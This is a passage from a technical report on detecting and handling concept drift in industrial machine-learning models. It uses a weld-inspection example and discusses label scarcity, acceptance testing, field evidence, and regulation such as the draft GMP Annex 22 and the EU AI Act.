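Training on the five true labels alone would give an estimated defect rate of 80% (four defects in five welds), although from a very small sample. Training on all 1,000 welds, with pseudo-labels for the other 995, lowers the estimate to 4/1,000, or 0.4%. The retrained classifier is 99.6% confident that these welds are sound, up from 95%. Even if each true label counts 100 times as much as a pseudo-label, the estimated defect rate is only 27%, so the classifier still passes them all.

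The usual label-free checks would make this look like an improvement, because the classifier's average confidence has risen and its predictions agree with those of the previous version. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* warns that pseudo-labels can cause errors to accumulate severely when conditions change a lot.

*A continual active learning approach to adapt neural networks to distribution shifts* (Bauer, Trattnig and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requests a label from a person only when a prediction is at risk of being wrong, then uses the labels to update the network. This puts scarce human effort where it is likely to help. But if the risk estimate comes from the model's own confidence, the method won't request labels for wrong predictions made with high confidence.

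### Updating a sintering model before the assays return

The sintering study tries to adapt a model before new laboratory results arrive. Sintering heats fine iron ore until it forms lumps. The study's system, DA-MSDL, predicts five measures of the product's chemistry, including its iron and silica content. The data cover 2,283 two-hour production cycles over about seven months at a Chinese steel plant. The initial model was trained on the first 1,500 cycles.

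DA-MSDL uses maximum mean discrepancy to compare the inputs from the latest five cycles with those from the time of its last update. It retrains only the final part of the network if the change is small, the upper layers as well if it is moderate, and the whole network if it is severe. It assembles at least 300 training examples, starting with any recent cycles that already have labels, then adding old labelled cycles with similar inputs, and then altered copies of the examples it has. A separate process corrects the final layers when the error measured with delayed labels has stayed high.

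When an input alarm goes off, DA-MSDL can learn about a new P(Y|X) only if some labels from after the change have already arrived. If assays took eight hours, only the oldest of the latest five cycles would have a label. The other examples show how similar inputs related to the outcome in the past. They can help if the plant has returned to an earlier state, or if the inputs have moved to a region that the old data cover. If a new ore behaves differently at the same readings, the model relearns the old relation from these examples. After the update, DA-MSDL treats the current inputs as its new reference, so the input alarm may not go off while the error persists. Only the delayed labels can then reveal the error.

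On the plant data in their original order, DA-MSDL's average error was 1.18% of the true value. The best of five other methods, a Transformer network, had an error of 2.25%, and the rest ranged from 2.79% to 13.57%. When the researchers shuffled the data, which largely removed the drift, DA-MSDL's error was 1.09% and the best alternative's was 1.25%, so its lead was much larger with drift. A version of DA-MSDL that responded only to input changes did almost as well as the full system, but one that responded only to errors did clearly worse.

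This is good evidence that input-triggered updates helped at this plant. It is weaker evidence about changes in P(Y|X), because the paper gives no figure for the label latency in the tests. The comparison also didn't include an ordinary network retrained regularly on the same assays. For iron content, DA-MSDL's squared error was 26% higher than that from always predicting the test period's average, so a low percentage error doesn't always mean a useful prediction.

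### Correcting a frozen soft sensor

ROAM, the system Zong and colleagues use to correct a frozen soft sensor, starts with a language model that takes in shift logs and maintenance records at the beginning of each operating period. The language model assesses whether five kinds of problem are likely: a fixed sensor offset, a proportional distortion, a hidden change in load, a faster or slower process, or a change in how the soft sensor's internal signals relate to the outcome. It also outputs its level of confidence.

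ROAM turns these judgements into an initial correction with a margin of uncertainty. As sensor data and delayed laboratory results arrive, it revises the correction by Bayesian updating, which gives more weight to more reliable evidence. It shrinks the correction when the evidence is uncertain or the situation is far from anything in the training data, so with too little evidence the prediction stays close to the original.

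The main test was based on a mineral thickener 50 metres across at a plant in Nanjing, China. The researchers trained the soft sensor only on normal operation, then tested it on faults and changed conditions. The hardest cases were "hidden" shifts, such as a change in the slurry's properties, which barely show in the sensor readings. The table gives the average error in these cases relative to the frozen model, a small recurrent network.

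| Method | Error on hidden shifts |
|---|---|
| Frozen model | 100% |
| All layers retrained | 99.8% |
| Last layer retrained | 98.3% |
| Correction from delayed labels only | 89.1% |
| Correction from labels and sensor data | 80.4% |
| Full ROAM, with the language model | 79.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the delayed labels and the sensor data. The language model accounted for about 3% of the total reduction in error, and replacing it with another language model changed the error by at most 5%. A plant could probably get most of the benefit without a language model, although the logs might help more in the first minutes of a period, before any laboratory result is available.

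The safeguards also reduced accuracy a good deal. Without the limit that shrinks uncertain corrections, ROAM's error on hidden shifts was 77% lower than the frozen model's. But on shifts that were visible in the readings, removing the limit made the error 9% higher than the frozen model's, whereas full ROAM's was 18% lower. Retraining all the layers did best on these visible shifts, with an error 29% lower than the frozen model's.

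A check is still needed when the parameters are frozen, because operators act on the corrected output, which can be wrong even if the validated model hasn't changed.

### The acceptance test needs its own labels

The engineers need to test a retrained model on labeled welds that were made after the change and weren't used to retrain it. If they test it on its training labels, it can look better than it is because it may have fit their quirks. The old test set isn't suitable either, because it describes the plant before the change.

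A test set also becomes less reliable as more candidates are tried on it. Suppose ten candidate classifiers all have a true error rate of 3%, and the test would wrongly accept each with a probability of 5%. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 40%. Testing them all on the same welds makes their results more alike, which lowers the risk somewhat, but the best score of the ten still tends to overstate that classifier's accuracy.

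A retrained model should be tested against the model now in service. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, points out that measures of forgetting show whether a model kept what it had learned, but not whether an update improves on the deployed model. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) describes a framework for such a comparison, tried in additive manufacturing, that runs a standby model beside the live one. In the weld plant, both classifiers could score every weld while only the live one decided which to reject. The plant could then test both on each weld it cut open.

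Sadeghian and colleagues put each new model through a two-stage trial before full use. In their experiments, removing the trial improved the overall score on 11 of 13 streams when each retraining was penalized no more than a single wrong prediction. A trial delays good replacements as well as bad ones, and when the penalty is that small, a bad one can be replaced quickly. The case for a trial is much stronger when each replacement needs weeks of labels and a formal approval.

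### From new electrodes to an approved replacement

The table covers the weld plant from the day it fits the new electrodes. The plant cuts open 50 random welds every day, and each result takes three days.

| Day | What happens | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The error rate rises from 1% to 3% | The change is sudden and lasting, and the readings still separate sound from defective welds |
| 8 | The last results from days 1–5 arrive and the alarm sounds | At least six of the 250 welds were errors, which has a 76% chance |
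| 9 | Technicians check the sensors and find the electrode change in the log | The log is complete and the sensors are sound |
| 10–13 | The plant cuts open 400 extra welds: 200 rejected ones and 200 doubtful ones that passed | A third of the rejected and a tenth of the doubtful welds are defective |
| 10–16 | The plant reserves its 350 random welds for the acceptance test | Nothing else changes during this week |
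| 17–18 | Engineers retrain the last layers and replay old welds that are still relevant | The new labels are enough to restore a 1% error rate |
| 19 | The last reserved results arrive and the replacement passes with at most five errors | A classifier with a 1% error rate has an 86% chance of passing |
| 20–24 | Managers review and approve the replacement | Approval takes five days |
| 25 | The replacement goes into service | The electrodes haven't changed again |

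The training data consist of the 400 extra welds and the 450 random ones from days 1 to 9, about 96 of which are defective. Finding that many defective welds by random cutting alone would take more than three months. Defective welds make up 11% of this set but only 2% of production, so the engineers have to weight the labels to match the production rate, or the new classifier will reject too many sound welds.

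Reserving welds from day 10 saves time, because the plant can start collecting test labels before training is finished. Even so, by day 25 the old classifier has made 4,800 more wrong predictions than a healthy one would have. At €10 each, they cost €48,000, more than the retraining costs. Sending doubtful welds to the ultrasonic test from day 9 would avoid some of these errors.

The acceptance test has a serious weakness because a classifier that labeled every weld sound, with an error rate of 2%, would have a 30% chance of making at most five errors on the 350 reserved welds. Those welds include only about seven defective ones, too few to measure what share of defects the replacement misses. If the replacement actually misses 25% of defects, the plant would need about 61 defective welds, or two months of random cutting, to show that it misses fewer than 40%.

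A quicker safeguard is to leave about 30 of the defective welds from the extra cuts out of the training data and test the new classifier on them. A classifier that passed every weld would miss all 30. These welds don't represent all defects, because the plant chose them with the old classifier's help. They can reveal a bad replacement but can't give an accurate miss rate, so the plant should continue to count missed defects after day 25 and keep the old classifier ready.

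If the replacement fails its test on day 19, the engineers need new test labels for the next candidate. They can use the random welds from days 17 to 23, but the last of those results arrive on day 26, so a failed test means waiting at least another week.

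## What do industrial operators monitor, and how good is the field evidence?

Operators of machine-learning systems mostly monitor inputs, predictions and whether the software is running. Few report monitoring concept drift. Field studies in manufacturing confirm that static models lose accuracy on real machines, but they provide much less evidence on whether a drift detector would detect the loss in time with the few labels a plant has.

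### Many input monitors, little monitoring of concept drift

The broadest picture comes from *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a November 2026 review by Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues. They searched four academic databases, a preprint server and Google, and screened 6,860 different results. They kept 60 and found another 34 by following citations. Each source had to describe monitoring that practitioners had developed or used, so simulations alone did not qualify. Of the 94 sources, 37 are academic publications, and the rest are mostly preprints and the websites of monitoring tools.

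The most common monitoring targets were operational measures (such as response time), changes in the inputs, safety, and changes in the predictions. Concept drift, which the review defines in the same narrow sense as this report, came last, with two sources. One is the paper on CDSeer, the method described earlier that requests one label per cluster. The other is a 2019 study of predictive maintenance by Zenisek, Holzinger and Affenzeller. Jourdan points out in *Addressing Concept Drift in Machine Learning-Based Monitoring of Manufacturing Processes* (2024) that this study treats drift as a sign that a machine needs maintenance, not that a model needs updating. Only one of the 94 sources therefore monitors concept drift to find out whether a model still works.

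The count exaggerates the gap somewhat. The review has a separate category for predictive performance, which covers many more sources, and operators who compare predictions with labels can notice a harmful change in P(Y|X) even if they don't call it concept drift. But 15 of the sources report missing or late labels as a problem, and only eight offer a partial remedy, usually an indirect indicator of accuracy.

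The review is also a poor guide to factories. Thirty-eight of its sources deal only with generative AI, and just one describes an evaluation specific to manufacturing. The evidence is weak even for the industries the review covers well. Of the 78 sources that present a method or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 include offline or controlled tests, and 9 include an evaluation in live production.

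### What 37 practitioners track

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 people from six organisations. Most participants were data scientists or engineers in banking, financial technology and e-commerce. One group, of four people, came from a small industrial technology company. The table lists some of the information the groups tracked systematically.

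| What the group tracked | Groups (out of seven) |
|---|---|
| Distribution or accuracy of predictions | 6 |
| Quality of the inputs reaching the model | 5 |
| Actions taken because of predictions | 4 |
| Results for the business or its customers | 4 |
| Speed and health of the software serving the model | 3 |
| Fixed limits on plausible inputs or outcomes | 2 |

Like the pump operators in the earlier example, the industrial group had censored labels, so it asked affected customers whether each intervention had been appropriate. Two other groups left a small share of cases alone to see what would happen, but the industrial group considered this too risky because missed problems were costly. Customers' judgements are an easily collected substitute for labels, but they can't show with certainty what would have happened without the intervention.

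### Evidence from machines and production data

Jourdan and colleagues, from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, ran the gas-sensor experiment described earlier, in which every model lost accuracy over 26 months. The models' confidence was well calibrated on data from the first ten months, but calibration deteriorated strongly for most models on the later data, and least for random forests. This deterioration supports the earlier objection to confidence-based accuracy estimates. However, the data come from a test rig, so they can't show how often calibration deteriorates in production.

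Jourdan's Darmstadt thesis combines a literature review with interviews and three case studies. The 15 people interviewed between February and April 2022 included in-house specialists, consultants and software suppliers. Thirteen considered changing conditions a significant problem, although some didn't know the term "concept drift". Eight reported missing labels or records, for example of faulty products or breakdowns. Several said that few models were in productive use yet, which helps explain why field evidence is scarce.

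In the first case study, Jourdan trained seven models to recognise worn cutting tools from the vibration of a small milling machine. He then changed the machine or process in four ways and tested the models again without retraining them. About half of the original test data came from worn tools, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

| Change | Effect that Jourdan expected | Average accuracy |
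|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.5% |
| Metal plate mounted slightly crooked | Low | 95.8% |
| Different spindle motor | Low | 83.4% |
| Cutter with three edges instead of two | High | 55.1% |
| Feed rate raised by 10% | High | 53.7% |

A 10% increase in feed rate, an ordinary adjustment, made the models almost useless. The new motor is perhaps more worrying, because a specialist expected it to matter little, yet performance fell by 15 percentage points. However, Jourdan wore the tools down artificially with a diamond-coated file to keep the amount of wear consistent, and naturally worn tools would vary more.

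Jourdan reports that tests on the model's inputs and outputs reliably detected the drift, both here and in a second milling study, where the machine had aged for several months between experiments. A short run of recent readings covers only part of normal operation, so he narrowed the reference data before each comparison to reduce false alarms. The tests could detect the changes probably because the vibration itself was altered. Neither study includes a change like the cracked steel.

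In the third case study, a model at a pigment manufacturer monitored the vibration of a sieve to detect tears in its mesh. Because the readings varied so much between production batches, Jourdan used preset triggers to start automatic retraining instead of an input test, and he found that this worked. Retraining this way needs no defect labels, because the model learns only what normal vibration looks like. But if the sieve is already torn when the model retrains, the model may learn to treat the tear as normal.

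### A forge and a furniture supply chain

The largest reported improvements come from *Robust Concept Drift Handling for Industrial Applications* (Trat, 2026), a thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology that used records from two German companies. The first, a forge, needed to predict how long each production step would take and supplied about 100,000 records from January 2019 to February 2021. The second, which handles orders for the furniture trade, wanted to predict delivery times and supplied about 1.5 million records from January 2022 to June 2023.

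Trat's method averages the predictions of one established model and up to three newer ones, giving more weight to models that have processed more data. A group of detectors monitors the prediction errors. If they raise an alarm when there are already three newer models, the method compares the established model with the newer ones that have processed enough data. If one of these has a lower average error over its lifetime, it replaces the established model. Otherwise, the method replaces the oldest of the three newer models with a fresh one.

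The method's average error was 43.85% lower than a static model's at the forge and 60.82% lower in furniture logistics. The table shows how much of this reduction came from simpler measures.

| Method | Average error, forge (hours) | Average error, furniture (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Static random forest | 2.09 | 11.6 |
| Random forest retrained on all data so far | 1.47 | 5.8 |
| Best existing adaptive method tested | 1.33 | 4.9 |
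| Trat's models with a single detector | 1.18 | 4.6 |
| Trat's models with the group of detectors | 1.17 | 4.5 |

Plain retraining cut the static model's error by 29% at the forge and 50% in furniture logistics, so it accounts for most of the improvement. Compared with the best existing adaptive method, Trat's models with a single detector reduced the error by a further 11.47% and 6.18%. Using a group of detectors instead of one improved the result by only about 1%. At the forge, the best version of the full method raised only one alarm in the whole dataset, so its advantage there must have come mainly from continued learning rather than from detecting drift.

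This is good evidence that a company should update such models. A forge can record how long a step took as soon as it ends, but labels for inspection and failure prediction are harder to get, so the evidence applies less to those tasks.

### Logs and operators as evidence

A maintenance log can contain information that the model's inputs lack. The proof that no input monitor can detect the cracked steel assumes that the monitor receives the same data in both worlds, but a delivery record could show a new batch of steel in only one of them. Engineers can't determine from the record whether the classifier's errors have risen, but they can use it to decide when to cut open more welds.

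Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, call this context-aware monitoring. They define context as any information beyond a model's inputs, predictions and labels, and reviewed 94 studies that use it. Context can describe the outside world or the technical system. It includes current states, such as an outage; relationships, such as which data a prediction depends on; and rules about what is plausible. At the weld plant, the same jump in resistance could come from a planned change of coating, a faulty sensor or a worn electrode. The production schedule and the calibration record would help distinguish these causes.

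A log entry can change how likely an alarm is to be right. In the earlier example, an alarm after six errors in 250 welds had a 68% chance of being right. Suppose the plant's history shows that a change of material or equipment accompanied 60% of harmful shifts but occurred in only 5% of other five-day periods. If the log contains such a change, the chance that the alarm is right rises to 96%, and the engineers can start preparing a replacement without waiting for more results. If the log contains no such change, the chance falls to 47%. The calculation assumes that the log is complete and that these changes don't make false alarms more likely. The plant would also need labels from past shifts to estimate the 60% and 5% figures.

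Much of this knowledge is informal. In five of the seven focus groups that Leest and colleagues held, judging whether outputs were correct relied on coworkers' unwritten knowledge. One e-commerce participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool." A participant in financial technology said that the team recorded every configuration change but did not automatically compare those records with shifts in the data. Operators may notice a strange result before any detector does, but they can only report errors they can see, so they would miss a crack inside a weld.

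The same groups described some cases where context helped. A bank used a map of its data processing to find the filter that had reduced its sample. The financial technology team got fewer misleading signals by checking for missing inputs and changed predictions together. Without a map of its own, that team spent two weeks tracing another fault. These accounts are recollections. None comes from a factory, and none compares the same system with and without context. They make a reasonable case for keeping good logs, but they don't show how many false alarms the logs would prevent.

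### Are there documented industrial incidents?

The interviews in Jourdan's thesis offer the most direct evidence of harm in manufacturing. Most interviewees who had seen a deployed model get worse said they usually fixed the problem only after it had affected production. One described being in a "wait and see" mode. But the accounts are anonymous and include no dates, losses or measurements that an outsider could check. Broken equipment or network faults caused some of the problems.

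The focus groups described individual incidents in more detail. In one, a faulty filter had removed a quarter of an e-commerce company's data, and the team noticed only after a few months. The cause was a software error, not a change in the process the model was predicting. Neither the interviews nor the focus groups identify a plant accident or product recall caused by drift.

This is weak evidence that such incidents are rare. Companies have little reason to publish them, and an investigator who finds bad steel may record the steel as the cause without asking why the inspection model missed it. To show that drift was responsible, the investigator would need the model's predictions, the true outcomes from before and after the change, and a check that the sensors and software were working.

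### Why published results can look too good

Many studies inject drift artificially, for example by swapping labels or adding noise to the inputs. These changes are often larger and more sudden than those caused by electrode wear, and altering the inputs guarantees that there is a change for an input test to detect. Real data avoid these problems but rarely show when drift began, which makes detectors hard to score.

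Jourdan's literature review reports that many manufacturing studies also assume labels are immediately available for detecting drift and retraining, and that very few systems go into production. The assumption is sometimes fair. In a 2023 injection moulding study that he reviews, the label was the part's weight, which a plant can measure on a scale. The detectors that used these labels performed best.

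Immediate feedback is much less realistic in the furniture case. Trat gave the models each true delivery time right after they predicted it, but nobody knows a delivery time until the furniture arrives. With realistic delays, all the adaptive methods would have learned later, and the ranking might have changed.

Trat also chose the best settings using the same data on which he reported the results. A plant can't do this, because it would need next year's labels to choose this year's settings. On the furniture data, the version with a single detector had an average error of 4.6 days with its best settings, but 6.8 days averaged over all the settings tried, which is worse than the 5.8 days from plain retraining. The best existing adaptive method was far more sensitive to its settings, most of which gave much larger errors than the one in the table. A plant that had to choose settings in advance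 might therefore do better with regular retraining, if it had enough computing power.

The gas-sensor data have several of these problems. Every run has a label because the purpose of the experiment was to identify the gas, so any shortage of labels has to be simulated. The drift has no known start date, and the ten batches cover different numbers of months, which makes it hard to estimate a steady rate of decline.

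For their drift-free baseline, Jourdan and colleagues tested on runs from the same ten months as the training data, and so from the same conditions. A deployed model never has that advantage, so part of the later fall in accuracy may reflect an unusually easy baseline. Training on the first eight months and testing on the next two would be fairer. The data are still useful for comparing methods on slow, natural drift, but similar results from several papers that use them are not independent confirmation.

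### What a fair trial would look like

A fair trial at the weld plant would run the monitor alongside normal production for a year. The monitor would receive 50 randomly sampled labels a day, each three days late, as it would in real use. The engineers would choose its settings using the first three months of data and then keep them fixed.

The researchers would also need to know the true error rate, which takes more labels than the monitor gets. After checking that ultrasound finds the relevant defects, they could use it to test another 300 random welds a day and keep the results hidden from the monitor. If the error rate were 3%, a week of these tests would estimate it with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. The researchers could then see roughly when the risk exceeded the tolerance, even if they never learned when the drift began.

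Natural shifts may be too rare, so the trial should include deliberate ones on a machine whose welds don't go to customers. Jourdan's milling tests are a good model. Some changes should be harmless, some should develop slowly, and at least one should raise the error rate without affecting the readings. The people running the monitor shouldn't know the schedule of changes. They should compare the monitor with a simple control chart that uses the same 50 labels, and compare any automatic retraining with retraining on fixed dates. The results should include the label delay, the number of defective welds that passed before each alarm, and the number of false alarms per month.

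Even a perfect score in a small trial is weak evidence. If a detector catches all five harmful shifts in a trial, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it catches more than about 55% of such shifts. To support a claim of more than 80%, it would have to catch 14 out of 14. Similarly, six months without a false alarm rule out only false-alarm rates above about one every two months. Few plants will have 14 harmful shifts in a year, so several would have to run the same trial and pool their results.

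## What do safety rules require once a model may have drifted?

Under current official guidance on industrial AI, operators should monitor a deployed model, control changes to it and keep a way to run the process without it. The guidance contains little on how to show that a model is still accurate when labels are scarce. Regulators also face a conflict because updating a model quickly limits the harm from drift, but the model was approved on evidence about the version before the update.

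Suppose the weld plant retrained its classifier every night. Each version would work for one day, and the plant would cut open 50 of that day's welds to check its judgments. Even if the version had judged all 50 correctly, the 95% upper limit on its error rate would be 5.8%, above the harmful level of 3%. The results would also arrive after the plant had replaced that version, so the plant could never show that the version in use was acceptable. If the plant froze the classifier instead, it would collect 350 labels on the same version every week, but a new batch of steel could make them out of date overnight.

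### Draft rules for medicines factories

*Annex 22* is a draft annex on AI to the guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the quality rules for medicines factories. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a group of medicines inspectorates, consulted on the draft with the European Commission in 2025. It covers models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Under the draft, these models should be static and always give the same output for the same input. Manufacturers should not use generative AI or models that keep learning during operation for critical work.

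A manufacturer can still retrain a static model and deploy the new version. But after any change to the model, its computer system, the process or the physical objects the model examines, the manufacturer must document a decision on whether to test the model again and justify any decision not to.

For the acceptance test, the manufacturer should divide the expected inputs into subgroups where relevant, for example by equipment, material or type of defect. Each subgroup should have enough test data to give adequate statistical confidence. The rules don't apply to car plants, but if the weld plant followed them and treated its 20 machines as subgroups, it would need at least 59 defective welds from each machine, or 1,180 in all, to show that the classifier misses fewer than 5% of defects on each machine. Random cutting finds about one defective weld a day, so collecting them would take more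 than three years.

The draft also discourages generated test data and labels unless the manufacturer fully justifies them. This seems to rule out substituting a second model's outputs for true labels in an acceptance test.

Under the draft, the manufacturer should regularly monitor the deployed model's performance with the metrics from the acceptance test. It should also check that the inputs are still of the kind it approved the model for, and define metrics for input drift. The draft doesn't explain how to monitor performance when labels are scarce. One of its suggested metrics is sensitivity, the share of defects that the model catches, which can be calculated only from labels. Yet the draft sets no minimum number of labels, no maximum delay and no frequency for the checks.

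A normal input chart isn't evidence that a model is accurate, as the cracked steel example showed, but a factory may be tempted to treat it that way because inputs are much easier to monitor. The requirement to review changes could help catch problems the chart misses. If the cracked steel came from a new supplier, the plant would have to consider a retest even though every sensor reading looked normal. The retest would have to use welds made with the new steel. If the usual supplier delivered a bad batch under the same specification, however, nobody would record a change, and the plant would again depend on its random sample.

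The draft is more helpful on where to set the tolerance. A model's acceptance criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how well that process performed. If human inspectors misjudged 2% of welds, the weld plant would have little reason to keep using a classifier that misjudges 2.5% while the inspectors are still available.

### When people approve every output

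The draft allows a manufacturer to test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. In return, the manufacturer should train that person, monitor how consistently they work and keep records. Depending on the risk, someone may have to review every output.

Reviewing outputs one at a time can miss a systematic error. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company that used an AI tool to rate how serious each departure from its procedures was. The company's quality team approved every rating. When reviewers compared a few months of ratings by site, they found that one site had never received a "high". The tool's training data came from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool relied on words such as "sterile" and gave low or medium ratings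 when they were absent.

Some of those events should have received a high rating. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data it wasn't trained on. This is one anonymous account without figures, but it is a plausible example of an error that approvers can't see in any single case. Comparing sites raised suspicion without any labels, although someone still had to examine the events to establish that the ratings were wrong.

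### The status of Annex 22

The European Medicines Agency reported about 1,300 public comments on the draft. According to notes of a February meeting, the agency expected to publish the final document by the end of the year (EMA, 2026). Industry associations at the meeting asked for more flexibility, including the possible use of generative AI in critical work.

The exclusion of adaptive models is now open to revision. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's working group of inspectors, told O'Connell (2026) in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* that the drafters would decide whether to shift the focus from the type of model to its impact on product quality and patient safety, and to how manufacturers can reduce the risks. At its *Good manufacturing practice* workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, EMA asked outside experts how the annex could accommodate adaptive models, how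 manufacturers should validate them, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards would be enough.

EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) listed presenters from industry and professional associations for all six topics and gave the longest slot to validation and management over a model's lifetime. The questions show that the drafters are considering a change, but not that they have agreed to one. According to Pharmaceutical Online, Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026.

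### Guidance for infrastructure and safety engineers

Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, for instance in a power station or water treatment plant. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies. It lists drift as a risk to productivity, safety and system availability. It attributes drift to new data that differ from the training data, and adds that changes to the production process can also affect a model's performance.

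CISA and its partners recommend that every process that uses AI have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual operation. They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop. They advise operators to update and validate models regularly, and to train staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature or vibration sensor. They also warn that false alarms can cause needless downtime and distract operators, which is a good reason not to connect a sensitive input test directly to an emergency stop.

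*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It lists detecting drift among the challenges of checking whether a system still works as intended, and how often to monitor among the open questions. Practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods. The publication is mainly about generative AI, so it contains little about soft sensors, and it gives operators no official method to adopt.

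Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs, as when a guard switch stops a saw. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), technical report TR 5469, applies this older engineering tradition to AI, though it offers information and does not set requirements. It explains that engineers can more easily show that a model is compatible with safety requirements when science already describes the relation between its inputs and outputs. However, companies often choose machine learning because no such description exists.

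ISO/IEC TR 5469 treats drift as a problem for verification and validation. It covers control measures such as redundancy, mechanisms for switching away from an AI component, and a supervision function that keeps the system within safe limits. Part 3 of its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, contains examples of application. It was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026 and could still change considerably before publication.

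### European law on machines and high-risk AI

The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027 (EU-OSHA, 2025). An independent body must assess six categories of higher-risk machinery before sale, according to a European Parliament summary. Two of these categories involve machine learning. They cover safety components and built-in systems that ensure a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", as quoted by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025).

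A camera system that stops a press when a person comes too close performs a safety function. The weld classifier probably doesn't, because it checks the product and does not protect people. A safety system that keeps learning during use seems clearly to be "self-evolving". It is less obvious whether the term also covers a model that was trained before sale and then frozen, and a manufacturer would need legal advice on that.

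The EU AI Act separately sets duties for high-risk systems, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how they apply. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German commission on workplace safety standards, the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products.

For machines, the European Commission must instead write the requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The regulation's general health and safety requirements apply from January 2027, so the AI requirements could come more than 18 months later. In the meantime, manufacturers may use suitable standards developed under the AI Act to show that they meet the general requirements.

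The rule most relevant to drift is Article 72 of the AI Act, on monitoring after sale. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act · Article 72*, an online guide, the provider of a high-risk system must actively collect and review data on how it performs in use, and feed the findings back into risk management. Article 72 sets no minimum number of labels. The provider is often a supplier, but the customer's plant has the laboratory results and repair records. Without a contract giving it access to those records, a supplier may be able to monitor little more than the model's inputs and outputs. For machines, the duties depend on what the Commission writes into the Machinery Regulation, so it is too early to know whether they will match Article 72.

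### Protection that does not wait for a drift alarm

Because detection can take weeks, a plant needs protection that works even when nobody has noticed the drift. The most robust protection is a conventional safety function independent of the model. For example, a furnace can have a cutout that switches off the burner at a fixed temperature, whatever the model recommends. The cutout needs its own thermometer, because if it shares one with the model and that thermometer starts to read too low, the model may overheat the furnace without triggering the cutout.

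Inspection can have an independent layer too. Suppose 500 of the weld plant's 10,000 daily welds hold safety-critical parts, and the plant tests all 500 with ultrasound regardless of the classifier's output. If defects are spread evenly, the classifier normally passes 2.5 defective welds a day among them, and 12.5 with the cracked steel. If ultrasound finds 90% of these, 0.25 a day get through normally and 1.25 with the cracked steel. Drift still increases the number fivefold, but 1.25 is half of what the plant would ship without ultrasound even if the classifier were working normally. This works only if ultrasound can detect the new kind of crack.

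Operating limits protect a process in which the model chooses a setting. Suppose engineers have shown that a furnace is safe at any temperature between 840 and 860 degrees, and a simple controller rejects any setting outside that range. A drifted model can then spoil a batch but not overheat the furnace. The engineers have to review the range when the material changes, because the range, like the model, is based on evidence from before the change. Limits help little in inspection, where "sound" and "defective" are both permitted outputs and the danger is giving the wrong one.

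A model can also abstain. Under the draft Annex 22, manufacturers should consider having a model return "undecided" when its confidence is very low. In the earlier example, 500 doubtful welds a day contained 60 of the classifier's 100 errors. If the plant sends those welds to an ultrasonic test that is always right, 40 errors remain. With the cracked steel, the same policy only reduces errors from 300 to 240, because the classifier is confident about the cracked welds.

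A classifier that abstains on unfamiliar inputs as well as low-confidence ones gives better protection when a new product arrives, but it can send more welds to the fallback test than the test can handle. If half of production moves to thick sheets and the classifier abstains on all of them, 5,000 welds a day go to a test that may have been designed for 500. The plant then has to slow the line or let untested welds through, and it should decide in advance which to do.

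### Approvals that expire

Returning to manual inspection is the broadest fallback, and a plant can do it without a drift alarm if the model's approval expires on a fixed date. Suppose the weld plant approves its classifier for 30 days at a time and renews only if the classifier made at most 33 errors on the last 1,500 welds randomly selected for labeling. A classifier with a 1% error rate almost always passes, but one with a 3% error rate fails about 96% of the time, and the plant then goes back to human inspectors.

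An expiry date limits how long a bad classifier is likely to stay in use, but it reacts slowly. If the error rate jumps from 1% to 3% ten days before the end of the labelled period, the plant should expect only 25 errors, so the classifier will probably pass that renewal and fail the next one. Daily monitoring should therefore continue between renewals. An acceptable classifier with a 2% error rate also fails about a quarter of the time, because renewal requires proof of safety.

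The fallback has to work when the plant needs it. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually. The weld plant could have its inspectors judge a few hundred welds each week without seeing the classifier's output, then cut some of those welds open to check the judgments. This would keep the inspectors in practice and measure their current error rate, which may be higher than before the plant introduced the classifier.

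### Updates approved in advance

A regulator can also approve a procedure for updating a model instead of approving each new version. The procedure would specify which parameters may change, which data the operator may use, which test the new version must pass and how to restore the old one.

European medicines regulation already has similar tools for changes to a manufacturing process, and Cuddy mentions two of them in the interview with O'Connell. A design space is a range of process conditions that a company has shown to give good quality and can move within freely. A post-approval change management protocol is a plan, agreed with the regulator beforehand, for making and testing a future change. Cuddy notes that such tools usually depend on a deeper understanding of the product and process. A company would have trouble meeting that condition with an AI model whose behaviour nobody can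 explain.

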